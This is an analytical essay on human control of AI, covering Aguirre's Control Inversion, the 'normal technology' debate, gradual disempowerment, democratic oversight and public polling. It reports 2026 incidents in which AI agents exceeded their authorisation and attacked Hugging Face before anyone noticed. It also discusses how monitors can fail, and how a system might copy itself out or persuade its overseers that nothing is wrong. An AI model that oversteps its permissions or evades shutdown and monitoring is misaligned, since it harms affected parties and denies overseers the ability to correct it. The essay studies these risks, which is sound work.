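Anthony Aguirre (2025), a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, argues in *Control Inversion* that people have meaningful control of an AI system only if they can understand it, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He gives three reasons to expect that they couldn't do this with a superintelligence. First, it would oppose their attempts at control and be better than they are at strategy. Second, even if it were loyal, it would think too fast and in too complex a way for them to follow. Third, companies in a race have strong incentives to hand decisions over to AI and neglect precautions.

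His analogy for the second reason is a chief executive who experiences time at a fiftieth of the speed of everyone else in her rapidly growing company. When she spends a week considering a proposal, nearly a year passes for her staff. They can't wait for her, so they make most decisions themselves, and the reports are out of date by the time she reads them. Alignment therefore doesn't guarantee control, because the company could faithfully serve her interests and she still wouldn't control it in any detailed sense.

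Jack Clark of Anthropic wrote in his newsletter, Import AI, that the paper points to "some of the hardest parts of AI safety". The analogy accounts for the time spent waiting for a person, which the off-switch game leaves out. A system that does in an hour what takes its overseer 50 hours would be idle most of the time if she had to follow every step.

But the chief executive could order her staff to stop work until she had caught up. The obstacle is that rival companies would carry on, so the argument about speed depends heavily on the argument about competition. If a rule made every company wait, as Amodei has proposed for new models, people could oversee faster systems by holding them back. The chief executive could also use auditors and automatic limits that work at the company's speed, though she would then have to trust the auditors.

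Aguirre allows that people might, in principle, reach a controllable superintelligence through formally verified systems whose abilities they expanded very gradually, but he thinks this would require a near-complete reversal of current practice. His main claim is that if developers continue as they are, AI will take power from people instead of giving it to them, and whoever wins the race will soon lose control of what they have built.

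Aguirre (2023) had suggested an alternative in an earlier essay, *Keep the Future Human*. He distinguished autonomy, generality and intelligence, and argued that AI can replace people when it combines high levels of all three. A highly intelligent system that only folds proteins, or a general one that does nothing without a person's approval, is much easier to control.

### AI as a normal technology

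In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) call AI "a tool that we can and should remain in control of" and reject the picture of it as a separate species. They think staying in control requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They expect AI to transform economies, but over decades, because people have to turn new methods into products and then reorganise their work around them.

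Narayanan and Kapoor's case for control depends on distinguishing capability from power. Even an extremely capable system can do little harm if people limit what it has access to. They recommend methods that engineers already use for other hazardous systems, such as audits, fail-safes, circuit breakers that halt a process when something goes wrong, and giving a program only the permissions it needs.

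Both sides can be seen as considering the same path, from more capability to more power to loss of control. People who worry about superintelligence expect capable systems to gain power whatever anyone does, so they focus on making powerful systems safe. Narayanan and Kapoor want to intervene earlier, by keeping capable systems from becoming powerful. The essay *Existential and/or Normal Technology* objects that profits and US-China rivalry will speed up adoption.

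*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) more directly attacks the idea that people can control AI without technical breakthroughs, calling it "deeply wrong". It also criticises Narayanan and Kapoor for inferring that AI is like past technologies from the claim that its effects arrive gradually. A gradual start can be followed by sudden change. The essay still accepts that some of their policy conclusions may be right for other reasons, because it argues that the United States should keep strengthening its defences without slowing down.

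Legal scholars have been more sympathetic. Jotwell, a journal where academics recommend one another's work, published a review that takes "normal" to mean that people can control AI "through normal order". On this reading, the essay is mostly about institutions. A court or regulator doesn't need a new theory of mind to decide whether a company was careless. This applies to harms that happen slowly enough for a court to deal with them.

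Narayanan's predictions bring him closer to Aguirre than the titles of their papers suggest. According to *Is AI as Normal Technology a Misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, he has described a future in which chief executives could defer to AI systems on most or all big decisions about running a company. The post objects that nobody would call this normal. This arrangement also raises the question of whether the executive controls anything. She can refuse the advice, but if she can't judge it and nearly always follows it, she is in much the same position as a reviewer who approves every recommendation.

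Narayanan and Kapoor are right that controlling a machine doesn't require outwitting it. People have used walls, locks and limited permissions to control dangerous things they didn't fully understand. Aguirre is more convincing about whether people will use these methods when doing so puts them at a disadvantage. An agent with few permissions is safer but less useful, and a company that gives its agents more access may get ahead of one that doesn't. AI companies also don't have to wait decades to adopt their own technology, since they can use a new model in their research before announcing it.

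### What AI agents did in 2026

Until recently, this dispute was mostly about hypothetical systems. In several incidents in 2026, AI agents did things their developers had not authorised, and people were late to notice and stop them. The most serious was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July. Smaller incidents followed later in the year.

These incidents show that AI can escape human control without being superintelligent. The agents were very good at some tasks, but people could still stop them, investigate what they had done and change their surroundings. During the attack on Hugging Face, though, nobody with the authority to stop the agents was directing them. In a paper dated the same month, Chin and colleagues had written that people could lose some control to AI far less capable than superintelligence.

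To control AI, people need to notice a problem, decide what to do and intervene. Control failed in these cases because the companies were slow to notice. Intervention worked once they attempted it, and they then paused some of their work while they strengthened their security. An off switch doesn't help someone who doesn't know that she should press it. The off-switch game leaves this problem out, because its robot always either announces its plan to the human or bypasses her in a single step.

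Narayanan and Kapoor could say the incidents support their view. Agents had too much access, monitoring was too slow, and the companies responded with better security, which is how engineers normally deal with failures. Aguirre could reply that the developers knew more about these systems than anyone else, had every reason to contain them, and still failed. Both readings fit the facts. The methods Narayanan and Kapoor recommend might have been sufficient, but leading companies did not apply them well enough, even to systems they knew were good at hacking.

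### What follows for more capable systems

The incidents don't show how often agents exceed their authority, because the public knows only about cases that someone detected and a company or its victim disclosed. Some happened during security tests in which agents had been assigned hacking tasks, so the rate in ordinary office work may be much lower. If more capable agents are better at avoiding notice, a fall in reported incidents could mean either that agents had become safer or that people were missing more incidents.

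They also don't show that the agents wanted freedom or power. An agent can exceed its limits because doing so helps with the task it was given. That is less sinister than a plan to escape, but not very reassuring, since Hugging Face was attacked either way. A system with an ordinary goal and no wish to survive could still have a reason to get around an off switch, as Russell's coffee example shows.

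The faster an AI system works, the more harm it can do before people notice a problem. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 steps an hour and people need 48 hours to notice that something is wrong. By then it has taken 48,000 steps. If its successor is ten times as fast, people have to notice within 4.8 hours to keep the number of unsupervised steps the same. If each step also achieves more, they need to notice even sooner.

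People can also speed up their oversight by using other AI systems to watch for trouble and look for weaknesses, as OpenAI did during its September pause. Whether oversight keeps pace depends on how much these defences improve relative to the systems they monitor, and a handful of incidents from one year are too little evidence to settle that. If the monitor is as capable as the system it watches, people need some reason to trust it, and if it is much less capable, it may miss the same problems they do.

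OpenAI was able to stop its agents because it could stop running the models. A system that had copied itself to computers its developer didn't control, or that could persuade its overseers that nothing was wrong, would be much harder to stop, so OpenAI's success doesn't show that people could stop any future system. Developers learned from the July attack where their security was weak while the harm was still limited, and each weakness they fix makes the same failure less likely, so the attack doesn't show that control is bound to fail. How much these fixes help depends on whether more capable systems fail in similar ways.

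Stopping a system can also become too disruptive to consider, as Collingridge warned about technology in general. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) argues that societies should prepare for the harm that their own emergency measures, such as shutting down critical infrastructure, would cause. With that preparation, people could stop a system when they first suspected a fault instead of waiting until they were certain.

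## Whose control counts as human control?

An obedient system gives control to whoever commands it, and that may be very few people. Suppose a company runs its warehouses with an AI manager that hires staff, sets their shifts and dismisses the slowest. The system does exactly what the owners ask and stops when they tell it to. People are in control of it, but the 900 warehouse workers can't refuse a shift or, if they are dismissed, find out why.

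In *The AI Safety Debate is All Wrong* (2024), the economist Daron Acemoglu argued that treating AI like a person makes people worry about the wrong things. Any technology can do good or harm, he reasoned, so what matters is who controls it, what they want and which rules bind them. He still thought AI should be designed to be safe, as cars and lawnmowers should.

His question only has an answer if somebody controls the system. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while nobody with the authority to stop them was directing them. But the question becomes more urgent as engineers get better at controlling AI. An AI manager that often ignored its owners would pose its own dangers, but it would also be harder for them to use it to exploit their staff.

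*Power and Progress* (2023), by Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, argues that most people shared in the gains from new technology only when they had enough power to insist on it, for example through unions and the vote. When the Luddites demanded a say in how employers used machines, most of them could not vote and the law restricted unions.

### The older case for democratic control

Richard Sclove made the case for public control of technology in *Democracy and Technology* (1995), by comparing technologies with laws:

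1. Technologies shape how people live together, much as laws do.
2. In a democracy, citizens are entitled to a say in the laws.
3. They are therefore entitled to a say in technologies with comparable effects, including how engineers design them.

Richard Sclove gives the example of Ibieca, a Spanish village that got running water in the early 1970s. Women stopped meeting at the communal washbasin, and people no longer gathered at the fountain. Nobody had decided to give up the village's meeting places. The villagers would presumably still have chosen the pipes if someone had raised the question, but they might have kept somewhere else to meet.

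Sclove wanted other countries to copy the consensus conferences that the Danish Board of Technology had run since 1987. At each one, a panel of about 15 ordinary citizens studied a technology, questioned experts in public and wrote recommendations for parliament. He also admired Dutch "science shops", university offices that did research for community groups.

The philosopher Andrew Feenberg argued in *Questioning Technology* (1999) that the interests of those in charge are built into a technology's design. He would therefore reject Acemoglu's premise that any technology can be used for good or bad, depending on who controls it. If the warehouse software allows only managers to change shifts, workers won't have a say in their shifts, even under a kinder owner, until someone rewrites the software.

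Feenberg thought users could change designs too. The French state introduced the Minitel terminal in the early 1980s mainly to provide information, but users turned it into a way to message each other. In the United States, AIDS patients campaigned successfully for earlier access to experimental drugs. Feenberg hoped that such pressure from users would lead to elected control of technical institutions, and not only to occasional victories.

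Both proposals have practical weaknesses. Fifteen citizens are a tiny part of the public, and parliament can ignore them. Denmark stopped funding its board as a public body in 2012. A panel that takes months to organise also can't review every new AI model. It could still answer questions that don't change with each model, such as whether an employer may let software dismiss people.

### How people could lose their say without any machine disobeying

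Sclove and Feenberg assumed that citizens who organised would have some leverage. In 2025 Jan Kulveit and colleagues described how AI might take it away, in a process they called "gradual disempowerment". The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, states and cultures have served people partly because they could not function without them. Companies needed workers, states needed taxpayers and soldiers, and cultures needed people to make things and pass on ideas.
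2. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute in more and more of these roles. Organisations that use it gain an advantage, and their rivals follow.
3. An organisation that no longer needs people loses little by neglecting them, so the pressure to serve them weakens.
4. Losses in one area cause losses in others. People with little economic weight have less influence over laws, and so find it harder to pass laws that would restore their economic weight.
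5. Eventually people can no longer reverse the process.

The outcome can occur without anyone planning it, and without any AI system seizing power or even breaking a rule. The economic and political steps resemble Dafoe's argument about competition.

The cultural step is less obvious. In the past, a movement that taught its followers to stop farming would have died out when they starved. This limited how much a successful set of beliefs could harm the people who held it. If machines did the farming, harmful beliefs could spread without destroying the economy that supported them.

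### Taxes and political voice

A state that depends on taxes from wages and workers' spending has a selfish reason to keep people healthy, educated and willing to pay. English kings called parliaments largely because they needed money, and the parliaments could ask for concessions in return.

Suppose a state raises 100 units a year in tax, 80 from the public and 20 from companies. A general strike or a tax revolt would threaten most of its income. AI then replaces most workers, and the state makes up the lost revenue by taxing the companies that own the AI. It still raises 100 units, but now 20 come from the public and 80 from four companies that pay 20 each. Any one of these companies can threaten to move abroad, which gives it as much financial leverage as the whole public.

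The government has broken no law and may have good intentions. But when money is short, it will be tempted to favour power stations over schools, because data centres need electricity and the state no longer needs many educated workers. If the companies object to a tax that would pay for the schools, ministers will listen.

States funded by oil are probably the closest existing parallel, since they depend less on taxing their citizens. Political scientists disagree about whether oil income weakens democracy. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive such a change if they exist beforehand. However, an oil state still needs human officials, police and soldiers, and AI could replace many of them too.

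Citizens would keep their votes, which are a separate source of power. But a government that loses an election leaves office partly because officials and soldiers would refuse to help it stay. Perfectly obedient machines in those jobs would not refuse, so better control over AI could weaken the public's control over its government.

### Would owners and voters let it happen?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critic's rough notes on the argument, accepts that most people could lose power but doubts that everyone would. People would stop earning wages, but some would still own the companies and machines, so the income would go to them. If AI systems earned wages, competition might drive those wages down to the cost of running the systems, or governments could tax those wages at more than 50%. The owners would also influence which culture succeeded, because they would have the money to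 spend.

The critic also doubts that the dozens of people who run the leading states and AI companies would let competition make them powerless. Truthful AI advisers could warn them, and a group that small, dealing with each other repeatedly, should be able to reach an agreement. The critic guesses that a world where engineers solve alignment but everyone still loses power is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

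If the critic is right, humans stay in control only in the sense that a few dozen of them do. This is a good reply to the claim that all of humanity would lose power, but it is not much comfort to anyone outside the group. Those few people's generosity would matter to the rest of the world, and others could at least try to persuade them.

The same notes describe a version of the argument that the critic finds more convincing. In it, about 20 leading companies compete across several rival blocs, selling AI that subtly flatters and manipulates its users. People come to think it is fine for AI systems to pursue their own projects, and they avoid AI that would warn them where this is leading. Cautious investors keep some control for a while, but their share of the world's resources keeps shrinking.

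Defenders of the argument reply that people can own companies without controlling them. Most shareholders know little about what their companies are doing, and AI could make more of their investment decisions for them. Similarly, a large majority of voters could probably pass a law to protect their interests, but only if elected officials still responded to voters.

Ordinary people could also use AI to defend themselves. Kulveit and colleagues recommended developing AI delegates that would faithfully represent people's interests and keep up with faster competitors. One of the researchers later wrote that such delegates would be better than only companies and states having good representation, but would not solve the problem. A company could presumably afford a better delegate than its workers. The same researcher complained that purely economic replies ignore where people's preferences come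 from. If AI-made culture has changed what someone wants, a faithful delegate will pursue the changed preference.

*The many paths to permanent disempowerment* defends a similar view, that people could lose power permanently even if AI systems shut down when asked and people had superhuman advisers that weren't scheming against them.

Another objection is that a slow process gives people time to respond. The critic thinks people will understand the problem much better once it starts, and will have powerful AI to help them, so most of the work can wait. This is reasonable for problems that stay easy to fix. But leaded petrol also did its harm gradually, and it still became harder to give up. A state that had already replaced its tax base and its civil service would be in a similar position.

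Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects more broadly that Kulveit and colleagues are essentially technological determinists, because they include feedback that worsens the decline and leave out feedback that would slow it. In his view, people notice what is happening to them, organise and fight back, so a society is unlikely to slide into catastrophe without serious opposition. He expects more branching and reversal than there would be in a smooth decline.

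Jedlička also thinks the worst disruption could come before the most advanced AI, because people act on what they expect. If enough customers believe a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. He uses the term "social singularity" for a break in society caused by the expectation that AI is about to reach such a threshold.

This is a good objection to treating gradual disempowerment as a forecast. The disputes over driverless taxis show that people organise long before a technology has replaced most of the workers it threatens. The objection is less reassuring about whether resistance would eventually succeed, because opposition movements have often won by withholding labour, taxes or military service, and AI could make each of these less valuable. People who want to resist would do better to start early. Jedlička's own list of social forces includes lock-in, which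 would help whoever was in power when it took hold.

In the notes, the critic also questions whether handing decisions to well-aligned AI would be bad, since people are often selfish and incompetent, and refusing to hand over control could be a grave mistake. Someone who values control only for its results should accept the handover if the AI decides better. Sclove's argument would still apply, because it rests on citizens' right to take part, whether or not they decide well.

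### What people say about control

Recent American surveys suggest that people want more control over AI than they think they have. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports a Pew survey of 5,023 adults from June 2025. When asked how much control they thought they had in whether AI "is used in their lives", 13% of respondents chose "a great deal" or "quite a bit", 30% chose "some", and 57% chose "not too much" or "none".

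In the same survey, 61% wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives, up from 55% in 2024, while 17% were comfortable with the amount they had. The share who were unsure fell from 26% to 21%, which accounts for most of the increase. Knowing more about AI doesn't seem to make people feel in control, since Pew Research Center's *Artificial intelligence in daily life* (2025) found that few AI experts thought they had much control over it in their own lives either.

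In a June 2026 Pew survey of 3,488 US adults, 53% felt they had little or no control over the use of AI in their health care and 63% wanted more say, according to Fierce Healthcare's *53% of US adults feel they have no say*. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) gives the margin of error for the full sample as 1.8 percentage points. Almost half were unsure whether their care had involved AI, and it is hard to object to something without knowing about it. Among white adults, 60% reported little or no control, compared with 40% of Hispanic adults. It seems unlikely that white patients have less say, so the answers may partly reflect how much say people expect.

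Support is stronger when polls ask about control by humanity. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. Most Democrats and most Republicans agreed. But "human control" doesn't specify which humans should have control. The warehouse's owners could agree because they want the AI manager to obey them, while its workers could agree because they want a person to review dismissals.

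Employers and workers both want control over AI, but often of different kinds. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (2026), a pollster reports that 86% of the business owners and executives in her research said full ownership and control of the AI systems, data and models they use should be a priority. Young Americans in her focus groups worried that AI was shifting power to companies and employers. Giving employers the full control that executives want could add to the shift these young people fear.

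Many Americans also distrust the motives of those who build AI. CBS News (2026) asked in May whether AI companies and developers were trying to encourage AI use in order to "give themselves more power", and 78% said yes. Most also thought the companies wanted to make tasks easier and advance science.

In September CBS News and YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults, with a margin of error of 2.5 points. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most respondents worried that AI would harm people by acting on its own, and even more worried that people would use it to harm others. Acemoglu would also rank misuse by people as the greater worry. Respondents wanted companies and the government to share responsibility for managing AI, and very few wanted to stop AI completely.

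Respondents to a survey published by the Future of Life Institute (2025) most often chose international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations when asked who should determine how advanced AI develops. Technology companies came next. The institute campaigns for restraint, so its figures deserve some caution, but the ranking fits the distrust of companies in other polls.

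People don't trust the government much either. *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (The Next Web, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 5,119 adults in which 67% did not trust the government to regulate AI and 59% distrusted companies. About four in ten respondents to the AP-NORC poll trusted neither party on AI. People can want the government to keep AI under control and still doubt that it will, so giving officials more power would not satisfy many of these people unless someone could also hold the officials to account.

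### Can safety concentrate control?

Whoever enforces a limit on AI must be able to find out who is building what, and to stop them. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom argued that if some future invention let almost anyone cause mass destruction, preventing that destruction might require extremely thorough surveillance and effective global government. He recognised that a tyrant could use both.

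Ordinary safety rules can concentrate control too. If only four companies can afford the required tests, they may gain the same leverage as the four taxpayers in the earlier example. Letting everyone have the most capable systems would avoid this but raise the risk of catastrophe. Suppose every organisation with such a system has a 1% chance each year of using it to cause a catastrophe, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so in a given year is about 4% with four organisations and about 63% with a hundred.

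That calculation favours keeping the systems in few hands, but it leaves out abuses that a small group could carry out more easily. Four companies could agree to help a government cancel an election much more easily than a hundred could. The best number therefore depends on which danger is greater, which could change as defences against misuse improve.

Some safeguards could limit the danger without giving everyone access. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar worried about AI systems that were loyal to one leader, had secret loyalties or were available to only a few people. They proposed making rules against AI systems helping with coups, auditing systems for secret loyalties, and giving several parts of government access to powerful systems. Under the first proposal, a military AI system would refuse some of its commander's orders, which would protect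 the public's control by reducing the commander's. The system could refuse those orders and still let people switch it off.

The power to stop AI is also different from the power to direct it. A regulator that can only halt training runs can't use the resulting models to spy on its critics. It could still favour one company by halting the other companies' runs, unless its orders had to cover everyone, as in Buterin's plan.

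Sclove's citizen panels could help decide when to lift a restriction, for example by providing one measure of the public support that the Statement on Superintelligence requires before its ban ends. Panels of randomly chosen citizens in several countries could hear the evidence and publish their reasons before legislators voted. Companies and governments would try to influence the panels, which would also depend on experts who disagree. But the companies that wanted to sell the technology and the officials who had the power to stop it would not be the only ones deciding whether to end the ban.
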